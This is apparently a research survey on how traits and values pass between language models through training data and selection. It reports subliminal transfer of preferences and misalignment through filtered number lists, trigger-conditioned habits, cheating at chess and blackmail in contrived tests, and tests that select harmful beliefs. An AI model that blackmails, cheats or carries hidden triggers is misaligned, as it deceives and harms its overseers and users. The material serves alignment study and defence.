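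In further tests, new agents that received the full record of earlier attempts did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not reduce performance. Liu then let each writer consult the full record but kept the 300-character limit. In the ten worlds where each model had lost the most, this recovered 82% of the loss for Astra, 70% for Sol and 40% for Terra. For the two stronger models, most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries. If a rule takes several attempts to work out, the early clues look unimportant, and agents drop them from the notes before any agent can combine them. In worlds that Sol could solve within two attempts, the chain lost almost nothing.

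Liu's measurements also allow a rough check of the stock model. In Sol's chains, a correct fact stayed correct in the next note 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If wrong facts behave like missing ones, the share of correct facts should level off where losses equal additions, at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. The actual share levelled off at about 50% by the fifth note. Doubling the rate at which missing facts appear would raise the predicted share to 72%. But each world has only five to eight facts, so these chains cannot show whether knowledge would keep growing in a richer world.

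### Who shares what with whom

Agents outside such experiments may have to decide for themselves whether to share. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to predict, with eight test points each. The agents had a message board, but nobody told them to use it. Of 13 models, those that did better alone tended to post more, and only three gained much from it. Google's Argon 4 improved most, from 0.63 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its agents sometimes agreed on which points to test before using up their tests, whereas agents based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 mostly posted results after finishing.

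Among the models that communicated, agents posted more when their tasks overlapped, as theories of human social learning predict. Two models posted most when test points were scarcest, and two others posted most when the number was moderate. Sharing improved performance, but Eichhorn and colleagues note that nothing could accumulate from one run to the next.

Choosing the right information to share can matter more than sharing a lot. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, studied groups of agents that combine elements, such as water and fire, into new ones, such as steam, which they can then combine again. A language model wrote and refined programs that decided which discoveries to send to which agents. Groups of ten simulated agents made 37% more discoveries with the best program than with the best standard method.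 Successful programs tended to send recent discoveries to agents that already had the ingredients to use them.

When Colas and colleagues kept the same timing and connections but chose the content at random, the top programs' average fell from 88 discoveries to 67, about the same as with no sharing. Discoveries in this game build on one another, so the groups meet the core criteria, although the game has only 720 elements to find. Most tests used simple simulated agents. With language models as agents, the advantage was 16%. The programs also need access to every agent's discoveries, which is feasible within one company but unlikely among competitors.

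## Experiments on which traits pass from teacher to student

A developer who trains a student on a teacher's text cannot pass on only the useful parts, because even answers written to teach chemistry reflect the teacher's opinions, manner and bad habits, which the student may copy. Most of the experiments on trained lineages measured knowledge or skill, but value drift depends on how faithfully students copy preferences and habits, including when the developer tries to remove them.

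### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can acquire a preference from text that has nothing to do with it. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a teacher model a system prompt that made it favour an animal, such as owls.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in a strict format.
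4. They trained a student on the remaining lists. It started as a copy of the same model as the teacher, but without the system prompt.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. Both groups trained on numbers, so training on numbers alone cannot explain the difference.

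Cloud and colleagues, who call this effect subliminal learning, also found it with a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. Its students gave harmful answers too, even when the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In one test, the student became misaligned even though the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and contained nothing harmful.

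Neither the researchers nor language models acting as classifiers could reliably detect the traits in the data. Placing the data in a model's context did not reliably reveal them either. In the chains of agents that passed on notes, by contrast, later agents changed because of the content of the notes.

The numbers passed on traits only between related models. Data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the work that *Nature* published in April 2026, therefore limits the effect to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. A base model is the model from which further training, or fine-tuning,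 starts.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs were.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. For an input (*x*, *y*), its output is *ax* + *by*. Teacher and student both start with *a* = *b* = 0.

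1. The question about the trait is the input (2, 1). Training the teacher to give a higher answer raises each weight in proportion to its input, for example to *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. The teacher's answer is now 0.5.
2. The unrelated question is the input (1, 3). The teacher's answer happens to be 0.5 here as well, while the student's is 0.
3. The student takes a small step to reduce this difference, again raising each weight in proportion to its input. With a step size of 0.05, its weights become 0.025 and 0.075.
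4. The student's answer to the question about the trait is now 0.125. It has moved a quarter of the way to the teacher's answer without training on that question.

The general argument is similar. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix *J* describe how much each weight affects the outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and the student's step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is proportional to |*J*Δ|², which cannot be negative, so no input can push the student in the opposite direction. Some inputs transmit nothing, such as (1, −2) in the example, where the teacher and student both answer 0.

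The argument applies only when both models start with the same weights, because it uses the same *J* for both. If the student starts with different weights, the changes that reproduce the teacher's numbers may not produce the teacher's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on images of digits or on the teacher's outputs that stood for digits.

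The theorem establishes the direction of a single small step, but not how far the student will move over thousands of steps on sampled text. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment only the teacher's system prompt had. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a system prompt shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns weights that produce roughly the same shift without the prompt.

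### The dispute over LoRA

Many of the experiments with open models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. LoRA keeps a matrix *W* fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and trains only those two. Their shorter dimension is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

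*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning depended heavily on fine-tuning with LoRA. With 10,000 examples, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. Without a system prompt, the figure fell to 13%, close to the original model's 9%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was too fragile to transmit behaviour dependably.

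Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, replied that the earlier comparison had used one learning rate for every rank. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. When the team tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect as training on new ones.

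Feng, Springer and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that accounts for small patterns across the whole dataset. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the examples instead. More examples make memorising harder, and a low rank leaves less capacity for it. The team chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so the percentages show how strong transfer can be rather than how strong it usually is. But the results for full fine-tuning refute the claim that the effect exists only with LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, from teachers whose internal activity the researchers had shifted directly.

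The reply also casts doubt on the obvious precaution of keeping the student close to its original weights. In Feng, Springer and colleagues' experiments, penalties on large changes increased transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead penalised changes in the student's output probabilities, most heavily at the start of training. This greatly reduced transfer while preserving much of the improvement on the intended task. A constant penalty, or one that grew later, worked less well. The two results may be compatible, since the teams used different penalties and tuned them for different purposes, but keeping changes small is not a safe general rule.

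A shared starting point was not strictly necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose initial weights and training data are public. They measured how often, and by how much, a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
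|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually small, although in one run with different weights and data order the preference rose by 61 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough to move the student in the teacher's direction but doesn't show that it is necessary. Part of the signal was simpler than the earlier work suggested. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that preserved only how often the teacher had used each number. The new lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. Two models that learned similar associations from human text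 might both link certain numbers with an animal, which would explain some transfer without shared weights.

### When the student acquires a neighbouring trait

A student can also acquire a preference that its teacher did not have. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from a teacher with one favourite and measured how the students' preferences changed across 30 candidates, such as colours, animals or cities. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

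The teacher's favourite gained more than any other candidate in 24.7% of 900 evaluations, compared with the 3.3% expected if the gains were random. In 56.4% of evaluations, a candidate from the same group, such as another shade of green, gained more than the favourite. Preferences rose across a whole group early in training, and differences within the group emerged later.

A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss a related one. In a longer lineage, each copy might shift a preference slightly further, until the descendants favoured something the first teacher did not. This would be value drift without selection. Zhao and Zhong studied only single steps between models with the same base, so this drift is still only a possibility.

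### Skills, conditional habits and cheating

Favourite animals and colours are simple traits that a system prompt can also produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases. The teachers and students again came from the same base model, and the training text was again unrelated to the trait.

| Trait | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
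| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicts an arbitrary function (share of variation explained) | almost no valid answers | 38% | 92% |
| Tries to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

The arbitrary function turned four input numbers into four output numbers by a rule that could not have been in any model's earlier training. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student trained only on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, none of which contained digits. It still predicted the function's outputs better than the best linear formula, which explained 27% of the variation.

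This worked only when the student could learn from the teacher's probabilities. At each position, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. The probabilities contain far more information than the pick, but a developer usually needs access to the teacher to get them. When the student trained on the picks alone, it learned to answer with four numbers but nothing useful about the function. The letter-counting student also trained on ordinary text, but it already had some of that skill, so the teacher's text only had to strengthen it.

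Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise found that conditional habits are harder to copy from text alone. Its teachers refused almost every request that contained a secret trigger, but students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit substantially more. By contrast, broader behaviour that helped on a benchmark did pass through number lists.

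In both the letter-counting and chess experiments, the student kept about half of the difference between the teacher and the original model. If each later generation also kept half, an eighth of the difference would remain after three generations. A trait copied this poorly would fade unless something strengthened it, such as a judge that preferred outputs from models with the trait.

### Gemini's habits survive filtering

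Developers often use supervised fine-tuning to teach a pretrained model to behave as an assistant. The model learns to imitate example answers, many of them written by other models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, rather than to reinforcement learning. The company does not claim that this applies to other developers' models.

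Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) examines three such traits. Gemini sometimes expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong, denied that the year was 2026, or used blackmail in a contrived test. To find where these traits came from, the researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another project, Olmo, and varied only which model had written the answers.

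The student trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared with answers from the models that Olmo's developers had used, and answers from two other Chinese models gave a similar result. Distress hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, and fell because the prompts were different.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. About 7% of the 10,000 mentioned a date, and about 5% led to role play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with another model's removed the confusion about the date, and replacing the role-play answers removed the blackmail. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. One explanation is that milder signs of the trait remain in the other answers, and the student infers its behaviour from them unless replacement answers show it a different way to behave.

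Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument somewhat, since small effects can pass between such models. The stronger evidence against subliminal learning is that the traits depended on prompts with a related meaning. Students were less confused about the date than their teachers but resorted to blackmail more often, so a trait can weaken or strengthen as it passes from teacher to student.

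*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced part of this with open models from different developers. Training Nvidia's Nemotron on answers from Google's Gemma 4 raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while using a third model to rewrite the answers to those prompts reduced it to 9%. Training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the same teacher's answers produced almost no blackmail. Traits can therefore pass between models from different developers, but do not always.

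### Does political censorship transfer?

A test from July 2026 appears to show the opposite of the Gemini result. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. They paired each politically sensitive question about China with a similar question about another country. For example, they paired a question about the Great Leap Forward famine with one about the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

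On 76 such pairs, DeepSeek's answers about China scored 45 points higher than its answers about other countries. The difference was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS model and −1.4 for the student, so the censorship did not transfer. The paired design is good because it separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. But the training data covered only finance, and all three researchers work for CTGT, a company that promotes its own distilled financial models.

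Conmy ran an independent test and got a different result. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts that are sensitive in China. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, an American model that had only been pretrained. It denied about 1% of these facts before training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, and about 35% afterward. Only four of the 20,000 had obvious Chinese political content, and Conmy removed them before training. Other political material may still have contributed.

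Conmy then added 660 questions about China. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when a more honest model did. As with Gemini's habits, adding good answers on the relevant subject worked much better than deleting bad ones.

The two tests differ in the teacher, the student and the range of the training text, so they do not show which difference matters. A plausible explanation is that GPT-OSS had already learned how to answer political questions and training on financial reasoning did little to change that, while Llama had no settled way of answering and took its general manner from Qwen. But prior assistant training does not always protect a student, since Nemotron had received it and still acquired some of Gemma's tendency to blackmail. Yu and colleagues' findings are reassuring about narrow training on a censored teacher's text, but much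 less so about using that teacher to train a general assistant.

### Values written down on purpose

Developers also use model-written text to pass on values deliberately. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with older versions of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers measured how often a model acted unethically in fictional dilemmas, for example by sabotaging a competitor's research to achieve its assigned goal.

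| Model-written training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Declining to act unethically in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, but used less than a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Direct training on similar dilemmas did not improve behaviour in such audits, so it could make a model look safer without making it much safer in general.

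The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of unethical actions was about 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

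Anthropic obtained the reasoned answers by adding instructions to the writer's system prompt, then removed those instructions before training. This resembles the owl experiment, except that the values are visible in the text. Claude was both writer and student, so a hidden signal may also have contributed, but the documents' visible content is a simpler explanation.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about values can also change what a model learns later. Models trained on different documents about the intended behaviour, and then on identical examples of good behaviour, could come to hold different values. The documents appear to influence which principle a model infers from the examples. In a lineage, the same synthetic data could therefore affect students differently depending on their earlier training.

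Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model worse in situations like those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did not differ substantially from models trained on documents about misaligned ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has gotten written values to transfer broadly, but this came after many rounds of improving the text, and developers cannot assume that a well-written document will have the same effect.

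### Which traits copy, and between which models

The evidence points to several channels that work under different conditions.

| What carries the trait | What copies well | Between which models |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns with no visible meaning | Simple preferences, and tendencies that the student already has in weaker form | Mainly models with the same base |
| The manner of ordinary answers | General habits, such as role play or avoiding a subject | Also models from different developers, but unreliably |
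| The teacher's probabilities | New skills and conditional habits, in part | Clearest with the same base and access to the teacher |
| Explanations of values | Principles, if the text is good and later training supports them | Best tested within one developer's models |

How easily a trait passes from teacher to student seems to depend more on its complexity than on whether it is a skill or a value. A cheating habit passed through numbers about as well as letter counting did, while a new mathematical function and a secret trigger were both hard to copy from text alone. A broad preference can leave small traces in every answer, whereas a rule for one rare situation leaves few.

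Hidden signals are a greater risk when a company repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model on that model's outputs than when it trains on a competitor's answers, though in the second case its model can still pick up the competitor's visible habits. Checking the text for a known bad trait is not enough in either case. Developers can learn more by comparing the student with one trained on the same prompts but a different teacher's answers and, if the trait appears, by replacing the answers on the relevant subjects.

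## How selection shifts values over generations

A value can change in two ways at each step of a lineage. The student may copy its teacher with a slight distortion, and whoever assembles the training data may choose some outputs more often than others. Either effect can be too small to notice in one generation but still matter after ten.

### Two sources of change

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates these effects. Suppose each of a model's outputs has a score *z* for caution, from 0 to 1, and the next model trains on *w* copies of it. The average score then changes by

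Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

A bar and E both mark an average over all the outputs. The first term measures selection. It contains the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive if cautious outputs get more copies and negative if they get fewer. The second term measures change introduced in copying, giving more weight to outputs with more copies. Δ*z* is the difference in score between an output and what the next model writes after learning from it.

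For example, four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for an average of 0.5. A developer keeps the last two, which average 0.7, so the selection term is 0.2. If the next model's versions score 0.05 lower than the originals, the copying term is −0.05 and the new average is 0.65.

Biologists can usually ignore the copying term because DNA replication is accurate and mutations do not favour useful traits (Nettle, 2020, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*). But the term matters in culture because of guided variation, as when texts in the telephone-game chains lost nearly all their toxicity.

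A small copying bias adds up if it always points the same way. If each model's answers score 0.02 higher for agreeableness than the answers it learned from, and nobody selects among them, a score of 0.50 rises to 0.70 in ten generations. A filter that slightly favours blunt answers can cancel this bias. If the answers it keeps score 0.02 below the average of all the answers, the score stays at 0.50. A developer who saw this stable score and removed the filter as unnecessary would restart the rise. In practice, the bias would probably weaken as the score neared the level the models favour, as in the chains that converge on a shared prior.

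Nettle simulated the opposite case, in which selection acts but loses. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers learn from five singers of the previous generation, and the simulation tracks how unpredictable their songs are. There are three versions:

- Singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who copy accurately.
- Learners choose singers at random but simplify what they hear.
- Singers with complex songs attract more learners, but the learners simplify the songs by more than this selection makes up for.

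Songs become simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical, so the direction in which a lineage's values move is not enough to identify the cause. A model might become more flattering because users reward flattery, or because each student exaggerates its teacher's politeness even though users mildly object.

The Price equation divides a change that has already happened into two terms. Both terms may differ in the next generation, so the equation does not forecast future change.

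### Forecasting values from the first round

Animal breeders make forecasts with a special case, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*.

In the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, the selection differential *S* is how far the selected parents' average is above the population's. The heritability *h*² is the share of this difference that the offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in the average. If a filter keeps answers that score 0.2 above average and the next model inherits three-quarters of that difference, its average score will be 0.15 higher than the previous model's. The equation assumes that copying itself adds no bias.

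In July 2026, a researcher applied this idea to language models in a five-week project on what the write-up calls "value dynamics". The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which have four and seven billion weights, to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. The models then went through repeated rounds of self-training:

1. The model wrote six answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred.
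3. The model trained on the answers that the judge had kept.
4. The researcher measured the value again on separate prompts.

For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, the trained model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the original model rated how insecure those answers were, from 0 to 1. This measured how the trained model described its code, not the code itself. The runs differed in the judge, the source of the answers and the source of the alternatives.

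Two measurements predicted how far the value would move. Spread is the standard deviation of the value scores among the six answers to a prompt. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those scores. Averaged over the prompts, they give the rule

shift in value = spread × agreement.

With a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the shift is 0.15, so a value of 0.40 moves to 0.55. Selection does not shift the value if the judge's preferences are unrelated to it, or if all the answers are alike, because the judge then has nothing to choose between.

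A fuller formula would include a factor for how strict the judge is. If a judge's scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six answers average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. This factor is close to 1, so leaving it out makes little difference here. If the judge kept only the best of 100 answers, the factor would be about 2.5, and the simple rule would greatly underestimate the shift.

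The table shows the average error of the forecasts on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecast | Error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Next value, from the average of the kept answers | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Final value of a run, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

In the 340 rounds behind the first row, the next value was usually close to the average of the kept answers, so copying added little bias in these runs. In 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the rest. The second row is more useful to a developer because its forecasts use only what the researcher could measure in the first round. Their error rose only slightly with distance, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, partly because most of the change came early.

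The researcher then added random errors to the rule. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones and ended about as far apart. Of the real runs, 89% ended within the range meant to contain 80%. Part of this match is built in, because the researcher set the size of the random errors from those observed in the experiments.

Chance could also decide whether the value rose or fell, and both happened in one set of runs that differed only in the random seed, which fixes a program's random choices. A judge's agreement depends on the answers it compares, and training changes those answers, so small early differences can grow. A forecast that assumes agreement stays at its first-round level doesn't account for this growth.

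In two further tests, each a single run, the researcher intervened partway through. One run had stalled because its answers had become too similar, and adding answers from the original model let the judge shift the value again. In the other, the taste for risk had climbed close to its maximum, then fell after the researcher switched to a judge that always chose the least risky answers.

The project covered two small models, two values and a few rounds of simple fine-tuning, so its error figures may not carry over to commercial training. The logic behind the rule is more general, because the Price equation holds for any selection process. A developer could detect unwanted selection before training starts by measuring spread and agreement for values the judge is not supposed to affect.

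### Which stage of training sets values

Low agreement may also explain why some stages of training change values more than others. After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually apply preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred kind. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

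Fine-tuning set the models' stances quickly. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration and came close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of training. When trained on Alpaca instead, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more supportive. Both shifts matched the training text, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts in stance were unintended.

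Preference optimisation on two standard datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although some of their figures are substantial. Supportive answers on climate change, for example, rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, such as length and tone, and seldom in values. In the value dynamics project's terms, agreement was low.

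To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that penalises moving far from the starting model, left support unchanged. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference optimisation can therefore change values if the data contain a clear contrast and the method lets the model move far enough from its starting point.

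Google DeepMind found something similar about safety-relevant traits in Gemini, using much larger models. Its researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. The fine-tuned and released models behaved much alike in ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful and harmless requests, and in how often they cheated on a programming task. This shows that later training changed these traits little in Gemini, but it doesn't rule out that such training could change them more.

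### When users choose what the next model learns

Users select outputs too, not only developers. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several versions of a picture, and the ones users pick end up in public datasets. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed a model that repeatedly trains on such pictures.

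In one theory, a user sees *K* outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^*r*, where *r* measures how much the user likes it. If *K* is large, each round multiplies an output's share by e^*r* and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose users like one of two kinds of picture better by 1 unit of *r*. The odds of the preferred kind then grow 2.7-fold per round. If it starts at 1% of the output, it reaches 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten.

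Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward, measured as e^*r*, rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Training on the selected outputs therefore satisfies users more each round, but it uses up the variety that makes improvement possible. Eventually, only the best-liked outputs that the first model could produce remain, unless copying introduces new ones.

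Selection can also shift traits that nobody chose. In one experiment, an image generator trained for ten rounds on pictures that a classifier was confident about, whatever they showed. The classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others, so the mix of objects became increasingly uneven. When two-thirds of the training data in each round were real pictures, the mix stayed roughly even, and the classifier's confidence still rose before levelling off. The theory guarantees that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the share of selected synthetic data is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of pictures users choose among. With four pictures, the limit is a quarter.

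Selecting outputs by conflicting preferences may also protect against collapse, as fresh data does. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) analysed selection that switches at random between two conflicting preferences, using the first with probability *q*. If each preference strongly favours its own kind of output, the model settles on a stable mixture in which the first kind's share is close to *q*.

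The mixture is less proportional when the kind of answer favoured under one preference also has some chance of being picked under the other. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and each preference makes an answer of its less favoured kind a tenth as likely to be picked as one of its favoured kind. With many answers to choose from, their equations give these results.

| How often selection uses the first preference | Final share of the answers it favours |
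|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 0% |

Minority preferences end up with less than their share. In this example, a preference disappears in the long run if selection uses it less than about 9% of the time, though the answers that reflect it would dwindle gradually.

Experiments with an image generator broadly supported the theory, but minority preferences had less influence than it predicts. Falahati and colleagues measured how evenly the generator's output covered ten kinds of object, on a scale from 0 for a single kind to 2.3 for a perfectly even mix. Selecting images by one preference gave a score of 0.03, while two equally weighted preferences gave 1.10 and five gave 1.69. But when selection used one of two preferences only 30% of the time, the score was 0.04. A 30:70 mixture of two kinds would have scored 0.61, so the generator had almost entirely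 dropped the minority's favourite. The theory assumes that each model reproduces its training data exactly, but real training does not do this.

Under ideal conditions, the final mixture also matches the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between parties, where *q* is the parties' relative influence. The outcome is therefore fair only if *q* is fair, and whoever runs the selection sets *q*. Variety can also be lost when the two preferences are too similar. In a simple simulation, the model converged on a compromise once their ideals were close enough.

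### When preferences follow the model

So far, users' preferences have stayed fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues let those preferences shift towards whatever the model produces, citing evidence that biased writing assistants can change their users' opinions. In each round, the preferences move a fraction *β* of the way towards the model's average output.

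Without fresh data, such a system has many possible endpoints, one for each kind of output. If one kind starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes, it displaces all the others, and people come to prefer it. It may not be the kind users would have chosen at the start. This is more serious for values than an ordinary loss of variety, because users at the endpoint are content with the model, so their approval no longer reveals that anything has changed.

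In the main experiment, users began with a preference for aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate the output. But with *β* at 0.01, the users' preferences could move at most 18% of the way to the model's average in 20 rounds. The experiment therefore mostly repeats the result for fixed preferences, and the stronger claim about shifting tastes rests on the theory.

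With enough fresh data, a system reaches the same endpoint wherever it starts. When 90% of the images in each round were real, the mix of objects stayed nearly even whichever preference users began with. But for preferences as sharp as those in the experiment, the formal guarantee holds only if synthetic data makes up no more than about one ten-billionth of the training set. The limit is this strict because the proof uses worst-case assumptions, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much fresh data a developer needs.

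The choice of fresh data mattered as well as the amount. Wei, Xie and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of object to keep at least 8% of the output. An even mix of real images did not achieve this when it made up half of the training data, but a mix weighted towards the four kinds did when it made up a third.

### Selection by an imperfect test

A developer who chooses models by their scores on a safety test selects for models that score well, and these may not be safe. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which is negative if the belief is harmful, and a test value, which determines how it affects the model's score. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but scores well, although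 nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

If the two values follow a joint bell curve with correlation *ρ*, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*) / 2π.

This is 25% when the test is uncorrelated with true value and still about 10% at a correlation of 0.8. In the simplest simulation, the share grew from 25% to 35% when the test was uninformative. Stronger selection made populations settle faster but hardly changed where they ended up. A higher correlation greatly improved the outcome.

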